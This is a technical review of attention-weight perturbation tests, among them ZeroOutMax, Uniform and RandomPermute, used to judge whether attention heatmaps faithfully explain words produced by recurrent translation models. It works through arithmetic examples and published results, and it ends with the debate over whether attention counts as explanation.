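When the bonus is 0.2, the result of ZeroOutMax depends on rescaling. With rescaling, A scores 0.87 and B scores 1, so the output changes. Without it, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the output stays A. The source evidence favours B in both versions, but without rescaling it shrinks to 30% while the bonus stays at full size.

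The same thing can happen in a real model that joins the context vector and decoder state and multiplies the result by a matrix. This is the same as multiplying each vector by its own part of the matrix and adding the products. Shrinking the context vector shrinks only its product, so the decoder state, and with it the target prefix, gains influence.

The unrescaled test does not always preserve more words, because it favours whichever word the prefix supports, and that may not be the original output. Suppose a story begins "Once upon a" but the source goes on to mention a planet, so the model correctly produces "planet" instead of "time". The prefix counts against "planet", so let its bonus be −0.4. Each state is a pair of scores, the first for "time" and the second for "planet". Let the top state be (0, 1) with a weight of 0.7, and let the average of the other states be (0.2, 0.8), since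 they also contain information about the planet. Rescaled ZeroOutMax keeps "planet", which scores 0.4 against 0.2 for "time". Without rescaling, "planet" scores −0.16 and "time" scores 0.06, so the output becomes "time". The unrescaled test would count "planet" as dependent on the top position, although the other positions contained enough evidence for it.

In the original example, raising the bonus from 0.2 to 0.5 also changes the result of the rescaled test, though the source states and attention weights stay the same. Two output words with identical heatmaps can therefore get opposite results because one is easier to guess from the prefix. With a bonus of −0.1, the model would still originally output A, but all four perturbations in the table would change the output to B.

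The result therefore describes the attention and the prefix together. This is not in itself a flaw in the tests, because whether a word relies on the attention weights depends on what else supports it.

The result also depends on which shuffle is used. With a bonus of 0.2, the first two shuffles in the earlier list change A to B, and the other two preserve A. A report that a word "survived RandomPermute" is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the number of shuffles.

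In the combined score, A counts as an unfaithful prediction with either version of ZeroOutMax, because it stays the same under Uniform whenever the bonus is positive. The choice of version affects this score only when a word changes under both Uniform and RandomPermute.

### Four diagnostic variants

In 2019, Moradi and colleagues ran four more perturbations to learn how the weights influence the prediction. They did not use these to look for contradictory heatmaps, and the faithfulness score does not count the words that stay the same under them.

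| Variant | Weights in the example | Context vector | What it investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroOut | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | When can the decoder do without the information from attention? |
| LastEncoderState | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) | How well can the last source state represent the whole sentence? |
| OnlyMax | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | How much does the prediction need the less attended states? |
| KeepMaxUniformOthers | (0.1, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8) | Does it help to add the other states with equal weights? |

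**ZeroOut** removes all the source information that would reach the prediction through the context vector at that step, but not what the decoder state already contains. The experimenter has to set the weights to 0 directly, because setting every score to minus infinity would make the softmax divide 0 by 0. The weights can't be rescaled to sum to 1 afterwards for the same reason.

In the example, ZeroOut leaves A with a score of b and B with a score of 0, so any positive bonus preserves A. This is much harder when A has to outscore every other word in a vocabulary of 50,000. Even then, a zero vector does not produce a neutral prediction, because the model still has to turn it into some output. Serrano and Smith met this problem when they removed every state from a text and substituted a zero vector. Some texts kept their original class because the classifier happened to assign that class to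 the zero vector. Serrano and Smith excluded any text whose class never changed. In translation, a word that survives ZeroOut may likewise be the model's default for that decoder state.

**LastEncoderState** puts all the attention weight on the final source position, so the encoder state there replaces the usual context vector. Translation models without attention used this state to initialise the decoder, but the model tested here was trained with attention. In the bidirectional encoder, the forward half of the state summarises the whole sentence, while the backward half has processed only the final word or punctuation mark.

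Moradi and colleagues found that the last source state was a poor substitute. They suggest that a model trained with attention learns to distribute information among the source states, so the last one no longer has to hold everything. The function words that most often stayed unchanged were ones that usually appear near the end of a sentence, such as full stops and question marks. The variant is not a general test of contradiction because the last position sometimes has the most weight already. The most heavily weighted position then stays the same, and if its weight is close to 1, the context vector hardly changes.

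**OnlyMax** gives the top position a weight of 1, so the context vector becomes h_max. Its counterpart, rescaled ZeroOutMax, keeps only r, the average of the other states. If a word survives OnlyMax but not ZeroOutMax, the model could predict it from the top state but not from the rest, as the heatmap suggests. If the word survives both tests, the model could predict it from either part alone. If it survives only ZeroOutMax, its support comes from the less attended states, contrary to the heatmap.

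A word may also change under both tests because the model's choice depended on the top state and the others together. For example, a model translating "Sie saß auf der Bank" might produce "bench" from the full context vector, but "bank" from the state for "Bank" alone and "chair" from the other states, which indicate that someone is sitting on something. OnlyMax barely changes the context vector when the top weight is close to 1 or when the other states resemble the top one.

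**KeepMaxUniformOthers** leaves the top weight as it was and makes the others equal. It removes only the ranking among the less attended positions, so it has no effect if their weights were equal to begin with and little effect if they were all tiny. The published formula gives each of them

α′_ti = (1 − α_max) / m

There are only m − 1 such positions, so these weights add up to slightly less than 1. The total is 0.9 in the example and would be 0.985 in a 20-word sentence with the same top weight. In the example, dividing by m − 1 instead gives weights of 0.15, 0.7 and 0.15 and a context vector of (0.3, 0.85). The discrepancy matters little except in short sentences.

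Neither OnlyMax nor KeepMaxUniformOthers contradicts the original claim about the most attended word. OnlyMax gives all the weight to the top position. KeepMaxUniformOthers gives each remaining position no more than the average of the original lower weights, which cannot exceed the largest weight. If the output word does not change, a heatmap of the new weights still highlights the same source word. Moradi and colleagues note that these variants could count as contradictory if the explanation were a ranking of several source words, because the order below the top position changes. They add that such explanations are mostly relevant to text classification.

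## Which test finds the most unfaithful predictions

ZeroOutMax finds the most unfaithful predictions in five of the six published comparisons. It clearly leads for content words, but Uniform finds about as many for function words. RandomPermute finds the fewest for both kinds of word. Nearly all the evidence comes from Moradi and colleagues.

### Models and data

Moradi and colleagues trained models to translate German and Czech into English, using 160,239 sentence pairs for German and 101,225 for Czech from IWSLT, a workshop on spoken-language translation. The encoder and decoder were two-layer LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they carry forward from one step to the next. Over three training runs, the ordinary models averaged a BLEU score of 24.85 for German and 19.68 for Czech.

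The researchers tested every output word. The German test set of 6,750 sentences gave 139,465 output tokens, and the Czech set of 5,716 sentences gave 115,993. In both languages 68% of the tokens were function words, including punctuation marks and end-of-sentence markers.

Attention in these models was usually concentrated on a few positions. The average entropy of the weights was 0.89 for German and 0.69 for Czech. If these values use natural logarithms, they match attention split equally among about 2.4 positions for German and 2 for Czech, in sentences of roughly 20 words. So the nearly equal weights that make Uniform ineffective can't have been typical.

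### The three tests compared

The table gives the share of words that each test preserved. For the later experiments, this is 100 minus the published score. A higher number means the test found more unfaithful predictions.

| Words preserved (%) | German 2019, content | German 2019, function | German 2020–21, content | German 2020–21, function | Czech 2020–21, content | Czech 2020–21, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
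| RandomPermute | 6 | 33 | 7 | 36 | 6 | 36 |
| Uniform | 11 | 53 | 10 | 52 | 10 | 52 |
| ZeroOutMax | 15 | 52 | 19 | 55 | 17 | 54 |
| At least one of the three | 21 | 68 | 24 | 68 | 22 | 67 |

In a 2020 master's thesis, Moradi calls ZeroOutMax the most effective of the tests because it gave the lowest faithfulness scores. This is clearly true for content words, where it beat Uniform by 4, 9 and 7 points in the three experiments. The case is weaker for function words, where ZeroOutMax led by 3 points in the later German experiment and by 2 in the Czech one, but trailed Uniform by 1 in 2019.

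Sampling error probably doesn't explain even these small gaps. The German output contained about 95,000 function words, so that error is only a few tenths of a point. Faithfulness scores could vary more between training runs, but the researchers didn't report that variation.

The later definition of ZeroOutMax may also have made a difference. Uniform, whose formula stayed the same, changed by only 1 point between the two German experiments, while ZeroOutMax rose by 4 points for content words and 3 for function words. But RandomPermute also rose by 3 points for function words, so something else may have differed as well.

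ZeroOutMax may preserve more content words than Uniform partly because it is a milder disturbance. If the experimenter rescales the remaining weights, most of the attention passes to the next-ranked positions. These are often neighbours of the removed word, and their states contain some information about it. In a 20-word sentence, Uniform gives each of these neighbours only 5% of the attention and mixes their states with all the others. A function word may need only a rough representation of the source, which both tests leave in place. If this explanation is correct, finding more preserved words doesn't necessarily make ZeroOutMax a better detector.

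### How much the tests overlap

ZeroOutMax alone finds about four fifths of the unfaithful predictions that the three tests find together. In the later German results, it accounts for 19 of 24 percentage points for content words and 55 of 68 for function words. The Czech proportions are almost the same. The proportions were lower in the 2019 experiment, at 15 of 21 and 52 of 68.

In the later German results, Uniform and RandomPermute together add 5 points for content words and 13 for function words to ZeroOutMax's total. The published totals don't show which of the two contributes more. Uniform preserved 52% of function words and ZeroOutMax 55%, but only 68% survived at least one test. At least 39% must therefore have survived both, so Uniform could add at most 13 points. RandomPermute preserved 36% of function words, and at least 23 points of that overlap with ZeroOutMax, so it could also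 add between 0 and 13 points.

The result for each word is therefore worth keeping, so that the overlap can be counted directly. Without that count, Uniform is the more convenient second test because it involves no random choice.

### The effect of repeated shuffling

Moradi attributes RandomPermute's last place to the misleading noise that a shuffle adds. The rule for repeating the shuffle could also be responsible.

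The 2019 paper by Moradi and colleagues describes a single shuffle that moves the largest weight. In 2020, they instead shuffled the weights until the output changed, and in the 2021 paper they describe doing this "several times". They must have set a limit, since the process would never end for a word that no shuffle changes, but neither the papers nor the thesis gives it.

Suppose that one shuffle changes a particular word with probability q. If the shuffles are independent, the probability that at least one of k shuffles changes it is

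1 − (1 − q)^k

If each shuffle has a probability q = 0.1 of changing a word, the chance that at least one of ten shuffles changes it is 65%, so the word would probably count as faithful. On a given model, the rule can only reduce the number of unfaithful predictions that RandomPermute finds.

Yet the later German figures, 7% for content words and 36% for function words, are slightly higher than the 6% and 33% of 2019. If every function word had the same probability of changing, the 2019 figure would imply q = 0.67. A second shuffle would then reduce the preserved share from 33% to 11%, and a third to 4%, but the later share was 36%. One possibility is that most words fall into two groups, words that almost any shuffle changes and words that almost no shuffle changes. It is also possible that the limit was very low, that the 2019 experiment already used repeated shuffles without the paper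 mentioning it, or that the new model was less sensitive. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

The rule also fits poorly with the original purpose of the tests. If a single contradictory heatmap with the same output is enough to discredit the original one, an experimenter should keep shuffling until the output stays the *same*. The probability of finding such a shuffle within k attempts is

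1 − q^k

The next table compares the probability that a word counts as unfaithful under three versions of the test, calculated from the formulas above.

| Probability that one shuffle changes the word | One shuffle | Up to ten shuffles, stopping at the first change | Up to ten shuffles, stopping at the first preserved output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
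| 0.9 | 10% | Almost 0% | 65% |

RandomPermute could thus rank first or last with the same model and the same words, depending on when the experimenter stops. Its last place in the later experiments is partly due to the stopping rule, though the 2019 result suggests that it would also find the fewest unfaithful predictions with a single shuffle.

It is more informative to run a fixed number of permitted shuffles and report the share that preserves each word. This avoids a stopping rule, and it would show whether words really divide into sensitive and insensitive groups. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) similarly took the median change in the output distribution over 100 shuffles.

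### Which words stay the same

Moradi and colleagues listed the words most often preserved under at least one test. They found that the three tests tended to preserve the same words, though at different rates. The thesis reprints these lists with identical counts, even though the overall share of preserved content words had risen from 21% to 24%. The lists therefore almost certainly describe the 2019 experiment.

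Among the function words, the end-of-sentence marker stayed the same in 94% of its 6,748 occurrences. The researchers attribute this to hidden units that, according to earlier work, track a translation's length. The decoder can stop when these units indicate that the translation is long enough, regardless of the attention weights at that step. The full stop that usually comes before the marker is probably a strong cue too.

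Translation models sometimes stop too early and leave part of the source sentence untranslated. A developer might look at the heatmap for the end-of-sentence marker to see why the model stopped, but heatmaps are especially unreliable for that marker. Moradi and colleagues advise against using them for this purpose.

The highest rate of all, 96%, belongs to "'t". The software that prepared the text split words such as "don't" in two, and once the model has produced "don", almost nothing else can follow. Other function words had much lower rates:

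| Function word | Preserved by at least one test |
|---|---|
| 't | 96% |
| is | 88% |
| of | 87% |
| the | 82% |
| that | 69% |
| full stop | 60% |
| can | 54% |
| this | 42% |

The low rate for "this" makes sense because grammar often permits "the" or "that" in the same place, so the right word depends on the source.

Commas, end-of-sentence markers, full stops and "the" make up about a third of all the preserved function words. Still, punctuation does not seem to be the main reason for the high overall rate. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that excluding commas, full stops and end-of-sentence markers would lower the preserved share of function words only from 68% to about 64%.

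Some content words were preserved just as often. "Bit" was preserved in 88% of its 105 occurrences, "course" in 87% of 91 and "fact" in 78% of 74. These words often end fixed expressions ("a little bit", "of course", "in fact"), so the prefix may be enough to predict them. "Going", which was preserved in 310 of 444 cases, often follows "is" or "are" in speech. By contrast, "really" was preserved in 37% of cases and "just" in 29%. Speakers can put either word almost anywhere or leave it out, so it is hard to predict from the preceding words.

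"Thank" is harder to explain in this way. It survived in 83% of its 89 occurrences, although it normally comes first in "thank you" and has little or no prefix to rely on. This is probably because many of the source sentences are very short. In "Vielen Dank", for example, both source states contain information about the whole phrase, so moving attention from one to the other has little effect.

Moradi and colleagues also calculated faithfulness scores by part of speech.

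| Part of speech | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Punctuation | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Adpositions | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Determiners | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Pronouns | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Verbs | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Nouns | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Adverbs | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Adjectives | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Numbers | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The order is nearly the same for both source languages. A model that knows a number comes next can rarely tell which number it will be, whereas English particles include the "to" in "to make", which grammar often requires.

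Research on Transformers gives some independent support for the result on particles. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports a finding by Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) that attention moves towards the source's final punctuation and end marker when the model predicts particles, postpositions and other words that depend heavily on the prefix. The vectors at those positions are close to zero, so attending to them adds almost nothing. The 2022 paper confirms that high attention to the end marker goes together with a larger contribution from the decoder's own information.

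The scores by part of speech don't match the overall score for content words. Content words scored 76% for German and 78% for Czech, yet nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs all scored below 70%. Only numbers scored above the content-word average, and there are too few of them to raise it much. Auxiliaries such as "is" would lower the score for verbs, but few nouns or adjectives are function words, so a similar explanation is unlikely to apply to them. The papers don't explain the mismatch. Until someone does, it is safer to compare parts of speech with one another than with the overall score for content words.

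### What the most attended state can do alone

The three tests measure how many words stay the same when the model's normal attention is altered. Two of the diagnostic variants from 2019 disturb only the less attended positions. OnlyMax, which puts all the weight on the top state, preserved 83% of content words and 71% of function words. KeepMaxUniformOthers, which keeps the top state's weight and spreads the remainder evenly over the others, preserved 86% of both.

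Under OnlyMax, the model kept a larger share of its content words than of its function words, the reverse of the result in the three tests. A content word usually translates one source word or a short phrase, and the source state with the highest weight often contains what the model needs. Function words seem to benefit from wider information about the sentence. Restoring the other states with equal weights preserved another 15 percentage points of function words but only 3 of content words. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the model may not need finely tuned weights for every source state.

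Attention looks more favourable when these figures are combined with those for ZeroOutMax than it does in the headline results. 83% of content words survive OnlyMax and only 15% survive ZeroOutMax, so at least 68% survive OnlyMax but not ZeroOutMax. For these words, the top state was enough to produce the output and the other states were not, as a heatmap would suggest. By the same calculation, the lower bound for function words is only 19%. At least 23% of function words survived both tests, so the model could predict them from the top state alone or from the others alone.

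The remaining 14% of words under KeepMaxUniformOthers changed even though the most attended position kept its full weight. Evidently, a small adjustment among the less important positions is enough to replace some words. The two most severe variants, LastEncoderState and ZeroOut, preserved at most 20% of function words and at most 2% of content words.

### Evidence from other researchers

No other group appears to have repeated the three-way comparison. The closest independent evidence comes from Vashishth and colleagues, who also altered the attention weights of recurrent translation models, in their case from English into German, and measured the fall in BLEU. One model scored 31.3 on Multi30k, a set of image descriptions, and 12.6 on a set of news commentaries.

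| Altered weights | BLEU left, image descriptions | BLEU left, news commentaries |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Random weights | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Shuffled weights | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Shuffling the weights did slightly more damage than making them equal, and the order was the same for a second model with a different scoring function. This agrees with the finding that RandomPermute preserves fewer words than Uniform. But all the scores are so close to zero that the differences mean little, and the comparison doesn't include a version of ZeroOutMax.

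Little of the BLEU score remains in the experiments of Vashishth and colleagues, even though Uniform preserves about 39% of all words in those of Moradi and colleagues. The main difference is that Vashishth and colleagues altered the weights throughout the translation, so each mistake could affect the words after it. BLEU also rewards matching sequences of words, which are rare in a translation that preserves mostly commas and articles.

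Part of the drop in score comes from switching to equal weights only after training. When Vashishth and colleagues used equal weights during training as well, the score on the image descriptions fell by 10.4 points instead of 29.4. A model can learn to translate moderately well from an average of the source states, but training with ordinary attention doesn't require it to.

In a separate experiment, they compared removing the most attended input with removing a random one. In translation, removing the most attended input generally changed the output distribution much more, but this effect was much weaker in text classification. Shuffling text classifiers' attention weights also lowered accuracy by only about 4 points on average.

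Vashishth and colleagues argue that text classification and translation use attention differently. In their classifiers, each word's attention score depends on its own state and a learned vector that is the same for every text. Attention then acts as a gate that strengthens or weakens each state according to its content. In translation, the score also depends on the decoder state, so the model can select different source words at each step. If they are right, the ranking of the three tests may not carry over to classification, and results from classifiers are weak evidence about translation.

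### How far the ranking applies

The ranking is based on one group's experiments with one architecture. Moradi and colleagues expect larger models to score worse, since a stronger decoder can guess more words from the prefix, but they didn't test this.

Both language pairs also have English as the target, and Moradi names other target languages as future work. The results for function words could easily differ in those languages. English uses "the" regardless of the noun, while German chooses between "der", "die" and "das" according to the gender of a noun that the decoder has usually not produced yet. The prefix is then less helpful, and the model may depend more on the source. If so, fewer function words would stay unchanged under the tests, and the narrow gap between ZeroOutMax and Uniform could widen, disappear or reverse.

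There are also no independent labels showing which output words relied on the attended source position. The experiments can therefore count how many words each test preserves, but not how many of those words it classified correctly. Human word alignments can't substitute for these labels.

One way to obtain partial labels is to add material that is irrelevant by design. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) describes such an experiment with a Transformer trained on the same IWSLT German-English data. The researchers translated 1,000 source sentences, introduced distractors, and counted how often an explanation crossed into the wrong material. They used the counts to compare explanation methods, but a similar design could help evaluate perturbation tests. If the most attended position lay in a distractor that had played no part in producing the word, removing that position in a good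 test should leave the word unchanged.

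## What a preserved or a changed prediction shows

Without independent labels, an experimenter needs further tests to interpret each result. A predicted word can stay the same even though it depends on the source, or change for reasons that have little to do with the source.

### Words that stay the same

If the model predicts the same word after ZeroOutMax, it didn't need the most attended source state, but it may have found the same information in other states. Serrano and Smith saw signs of this in text classification when they applied their stepwise removal of the top-ranked states to classifiers with different encoders. A recurrent encoder can carry information between any two words in a text, while a convolutional encoder mixes each word only with its near neighbours. The simplest classifiers had no encoder, so each state described a single word.

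Among classifiers that attended to individual words, those with recurrent encoders kept their original decision longest, often until a large share of the states had been removed. The decision changed much sooner with convolutional encoders, and sooner still without an encoder. The recurrent encoders had apparently spread the evidence for the class over many states. The translation models of Moradi and colleagues also have recurrent encoders, so a predicted word that stays the same when one state is removed may well depend on neighboring states.

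The source can also contain the same information more than once. In "zwei Kinder spielen" ("two children are playing"), the numeral, the noun and the verb all indicate a plural. A model could choose "are" over "is" even if any one of them were missing.

To find out whether a preserved word depends on some other position, the experimenter can remove positions in a different order. Serrano and Smith ranked states by the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in a state's attention weight affects the model's confidence in its decision. For ten of their 16 classifiers with encoders, more than half of the documents took fewer removals to change the decision in gradient order than in attention order. If a translated word survives ZeroOutMax but changes when the experimenter removes the state with the largest gradient, the heatmap was misleading about which position mattered, but the prediction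 still depended on the source.

### How far the context vector moved

A predicted word may also stay the same because the test was weak. A test that changed nothing would preserve every word and so report the largest number of unfaithful predictions.

The obvious control is to report how far each test moves the context vector relative to its original length:

d_t = ‖c′_t − c_t‖ / ‖c_t‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. In the earlier three-word example, the context vector was (0.3, 0.9), which has a length of 0.95. The tests move it by quite different amounts:

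| Test | New context vector | d_t |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.46 |
| ZeroOutMax, rescaled | (1, 0.67) | 0.78 |
| RandomPermute, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.89 |
| ZeroOut | (0, 0) | 1 |

If a word stayed the same only under Uniform here, that would probably be because Uniform moved the context vector least. The order of the tests by how far they move the vector will differ from step to step, so the experimenter has to calculate d_t for every word and test. The experimenter could then compare the tests on words for which they moved the vector by similar amounts.

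A large d_t doesn't guarantee a strong test, because the function g, which scores the output words, may hardly respond to movement in some directions. The fall in the original word's probability shows how much the prediction responded. If the vector moved a long way and the probability stayed at 0.95, the model was insensitive to that change.

### Comparing the top position with a random one

A changed prediction also needs a baseline. If removing any source position would have changed the predicted word, the change is weak evidence that the model relies especially on the most attended one.

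Serrano and Smith ran this comparison on classifiers that first summarise each sentence and then attend over the sentence summaries, usually ten or fewer per document. One dataset consisted of questions from Yahoo Answers, which the classifier had to sort into ten topics. The other three consisted of reviews, for which it had to predict the rating. For each document, the researchers removed the most attended sentence, rescaled the remaining weights and recorded the predicted class. They then restored the original weights and did the same with a randomly chosen sentence. On Yahoo Answers, the documents divided as follows:

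| | Removing a random sentence changes the class | Removing a random sentence doesn't change it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the top sentence changes the class | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| Removing the top sentence doesn't change it | 1.3% | 89.6% |

Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the predicted class in about 9% of documents, while removing a random sentence changed it in about 2%. The attention weights therefore contained some information about which sentences mattered, which the 9% alone would not show.

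In a minority of documents, removing the random sentence shifted the output distribution more than removing the sentence with the highest attention weight. The two sentences usually had similar weights in these documents, which is reassuring. But even when the top sentence's weight was 0.4 higher, removing it often had almost the same effect as removing the random one.

Serrano and Smith warn that changed decisions are probably too coarse a measure for translation, where "almost anything might flip the decision" because there are so many possible outputs. This makes the random baseline more important. In the German-English model of Moradi and colleagues, ZeroOutMax changed 81% of content words. If removing a random position had changed only 5%, the attention weights would be a good guide to the important positions, but if it had changed 75%, the predictions would just be fragile. Moradi and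 colleagues didn't report such a baseline. The closest evidence comes from Vashishth and colleagues, who found in their comparison that the top position generally had the larger effect in translation.

Part of the top position's larger effect follows from the arithmetic. The formula for the shift under rescaled ZeroOutMax holds for any position, so removing one with little weight usually moves the context vector very little. In the three-word example, removing the top position gives a d_t of 0.78, while removing each of the others alone gives 0.13 and 0.19. A larger average effect from removing the top position is therefore expected. A more informative test would compare it with other removals that move the vector equally far, such as removing several lower-ranked positions together.

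Source sentences are short enough that the experimenter can remove every position in turn and see where the top one ranks, rather than rely on one random draw.

### Words that change

If the predicted word changes, the model may have lost information it needed, or the decoder may have received an off-distribution input and produced something arbitrary. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines this problem in text classifiers, where researchers remove words from the input and measure how much the model's confidence falls.

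Hase and colleagues argue that when replacing words lowers a particular trained model's confidence, the cause is unambiguous, because the experimenter's replacement changed the prediction. They therefore don't fully accept the usual objection that nobody can tell whether the confidence fell because information was missing or because the altered text was unfamiliar. Asking what would have happened if the altered text had been familiar, they argue, means asking about a different model with different training data.

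Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on an unfamiliar input the output depends heavily on other things, such as the model's random initial weights.

They illustrate this with a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the experimenter replaces the word with a special placeholder and records the fall in confidence. The input is then just the placeholder, whatever the original word was. The placeholder never appeared in the classification training, so the model had no chance to learn a sensible answer for it. Every explanation therefore compares the original prediction with the same largely arbitrary one.

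A perturbed context vector raises the same problem. If "century" becomes "decade" after a perturbation, the perturbation caused the change. But the choice of "decade", and perhaps whether the word changes at all, may depend on how this particular decoder handles unfamiliar vectors. One control that follows from the argument is to train several models from different random starting points and run the same test on each. If a word changes in all of them, the change is less likely to be an accident of initialisation.

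Hase and colleagues prefer to make the altered inputs familiar through training. They gave their classifiers a second copy of each training example, with the same label but a random 50% to 95% of the words replaced. The classifiers became much more robust to missing words, while their accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The choice of replacement also affected how unfamiliar the inputs were, but this training helped far more.

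The equivalent for translation would be to perturb attention weights during training while still training the model to produce the correct output. This would be a drawback for anyone who wants to explain an existing system, because the results would describe the retrained model instead.

### The commas that survived ZeroOut

An unfamiliar input can also make a *preserved* word misleading. When Moradi and colleagues set the context vector to zero, a method they call ZeroOut, the only words preserved were commas, which made up 9% of function words. They conclude that the decoder's language model, its ability to predict the next word from the target prefix, is strong enough to produce commas without attention.

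The published counts suggest another explanation, though Moradi and colleagues didn't test it. The decoder may have written a comma whenever the context vector was zero, regardless of the prefix. Their output contained about 94,800 function words, and 9% of these is about 8,500. The whole output contained 8,582 commas, so nearly all of them must have been preserved. A decoder that behaved this way would preserve all 8,582, which also rounds to 9% of the function words.

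Two further counts fit this explanation. Allowing for rounding, at least 8,000 commas survived ZeroOut, but only 7,329 survived at least one of the three main tests. So several hundred commas must have changed under all three, ZeroOutMax, Uniform and RandomPermute, yet stayed the same under ZeroOut, when the decoder received effectively no context vector. This isn't conclusive, because the three main tests may have given the decoder evidence for a different word, while ZeroOut gave it none.

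The results for the end-of-sentence marker are harder to reconcile with a strong language model. The marker was often preserved in the main tests, supposedly because units in the decoder track length. ZeroOut leaves the decoder state intact, so these units should still have been able to signal the end, but no markers were preserved under ZeroOut. The comma was also the most common token in the output, which makes it a natural default for a decoder with no other information.

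An easy check would be to count how many *other* words turned into commas. If most of them did, ZeroOut would show only how the decoder responds to a zero vector. The test would then provide no evidence about whether the decoder can predict commas without the source, and the loss of every content word would be much weaker evidence that predicting content words requires it.

### The last source state

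LastEncoderState, which uses the final source state as the context vector, preserved 20% of function words and 2% of content words. It preserved 99% of end-of-sentence markers and 98% of full stops, which together made up about two thirds of the preserved function words.

A single default word can't explain this result, because the model produced a full stop at one step and the end-of-sentence marker at the next. The experimenter supplies the same context vector at every step of a sentence, so the decoder state must have made the difference. The model also kept question marks in 88% of cases, so it didn't end every sentence with a full stop.

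These words may have survived because the substitution changed very little. When the model is about to write a full stop, it may already be attending mainly to the last source position, which usually holds the source's full stop. Consistent with this, only 60% of full stops survived at least one of the three main tests, which usually move attention away from the top position. The value of d_t at each full stop would show whether the context vector had changed.

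As with ZeroOut, the experimenter should also count how many mid-sentence words changed to full stops. A model that tends to end the sentence whenever it receives the last source state would preserve sentence-final tokens for that reason alone.

### Choosing replacement values

Every perturbation replaces the original context vector, and each replacement carries a risk. ZeroOut uses a zero vector, which the decoder won't have received in ordinary training, and Uniform uses an average that still contains information about the sentence.

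An experimenter could remove information about this particular sentence without using a zero vector by replacing its context vector with the average of those from many other sentences. But the average may not resemble any of them. If half of the context vectors were close to (1, 0) and half close to (0, 1), their average would be about (0.5, 0.5), which is unlike either group.

Another option is to replace the context vector with one from a step of an unrelated sentence. The decoder could receive such a vector in normal use, though not together with its current state. The new vector may also be strong evidence for the wrong word. If a vector from a sentence about fishing changes "century" to "boat", the model may have responded normally to misleading evidence. It makes sense to draw many such vectors and report the share that preserve the original word. If nearly all of them preserve it,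 the word probably depends on the target prefix and whatever source information the decoder state already holds.

If the predicted word changes with every kind of replacement, one peculiar vector is less likely to have caused the change. If the results differ between replacements, the experimenter should report them separately, because picking the replacement that preserves the most words, or the fewest, would determine the conclusion in advance.

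Vashishth and colleagues' experiments with equal weights indicate roughly how much the model's unfamiliarity with the replacement matters. The table compares models trained and tested with equal weights to models given equal weights only in testing. All of them use the scoring function of Bahdanau and colleagues. The first three rows show accuracy, and the last two show BLEU.

| Task | Score with ordinary attention | Fall with equal weights in training and testing | Fall with equal weights only in testing |
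|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.7 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 75.7 | 41.8 | 42.9 |
| Questions about news articles | 63.4 | 30.8 | 55.9 |
| Translating image descriptions | 31.3 | 10.4 | 29.4 |
| Translating news commentaries | 12.6 | 8.7 | 11.8 |

Training the film-review classifier with equal weights removed most of the damage. For translation, the same training removed about two thirds of the damage on image descriptions but only about a quarter on news commentaries.

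The difference between the two falls is only a rough measure of unfamiliarity, because a model trained with equal attention weights can also learn to translate differently, for example by storing information differently in its source states. The comparison does show that a large fall at test time can greatly overstate how much a task requires attention to select particular positions.

### Whether a second heatmap discredits the first

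The controls described so far concern individual predictions. Researchers also disagree about whether finding a second set of weights that gives the same output is a good reason to distrust the original heatmap.

Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that it is. They shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and found many cases in which the prediction barely moved even though one word had originally received a large weight. They then searched deliberately for what they called adversarial attention, weights as different as possible from the originals that still give nearly the same output. For one alternative set of weights α′, the search can be written as

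maximise JS(α′, α) subject to TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) ≤ ε

Here ŷ and ŷ′ are the output distributions with the original and alternative weights, and ε is the largest change that counts as negligible. For many texts, the search found alternative weights whose JS divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of about 0.69. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the model's output was 0.01 in both cases.

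The exceptions included recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where changing the attention altered the positive predictions. The researchers suspected that a few words in these summaries were such clear indicators that the model depended on them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that a classifier may not need its attention. They retrained the classifiers with equal attention weights and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. On two news datasets, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped these datasets because altering weights that contribute almost nothing is a poor test of whether the weights explain anything. On the diabetes task, the drop was larger, from 0.775 to 0.706.

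They also object to choosing new weights separately for each text. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the text, and the rest of the model learns to use them. An outside search for weights on a single text might find ones that no trained model would produce. *Attention is not Explanation* partly concedes this, noting that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the trained attention layer.

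Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending differently. For each text, the training minimised

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

The subscript b marks the original model and a marks the imitation. KL is another measure of the difference between two distributions, and a larger λ rewards more unusual attention. On film reviews, one imitation matched the original's F1 score (0.906 against 0.902), although its attention differed by an average JS of 0.405. But the alternatives were less extreme than those found by the search on individual texts.

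Some difference between heatmaps is also normal. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting points, the attention for negative cases in the diabetes data already varied a great deal. An alternative heatmap is therefore less striking for one of these cases than for a brief film review, where attention stayed fairly stable across the eight models.

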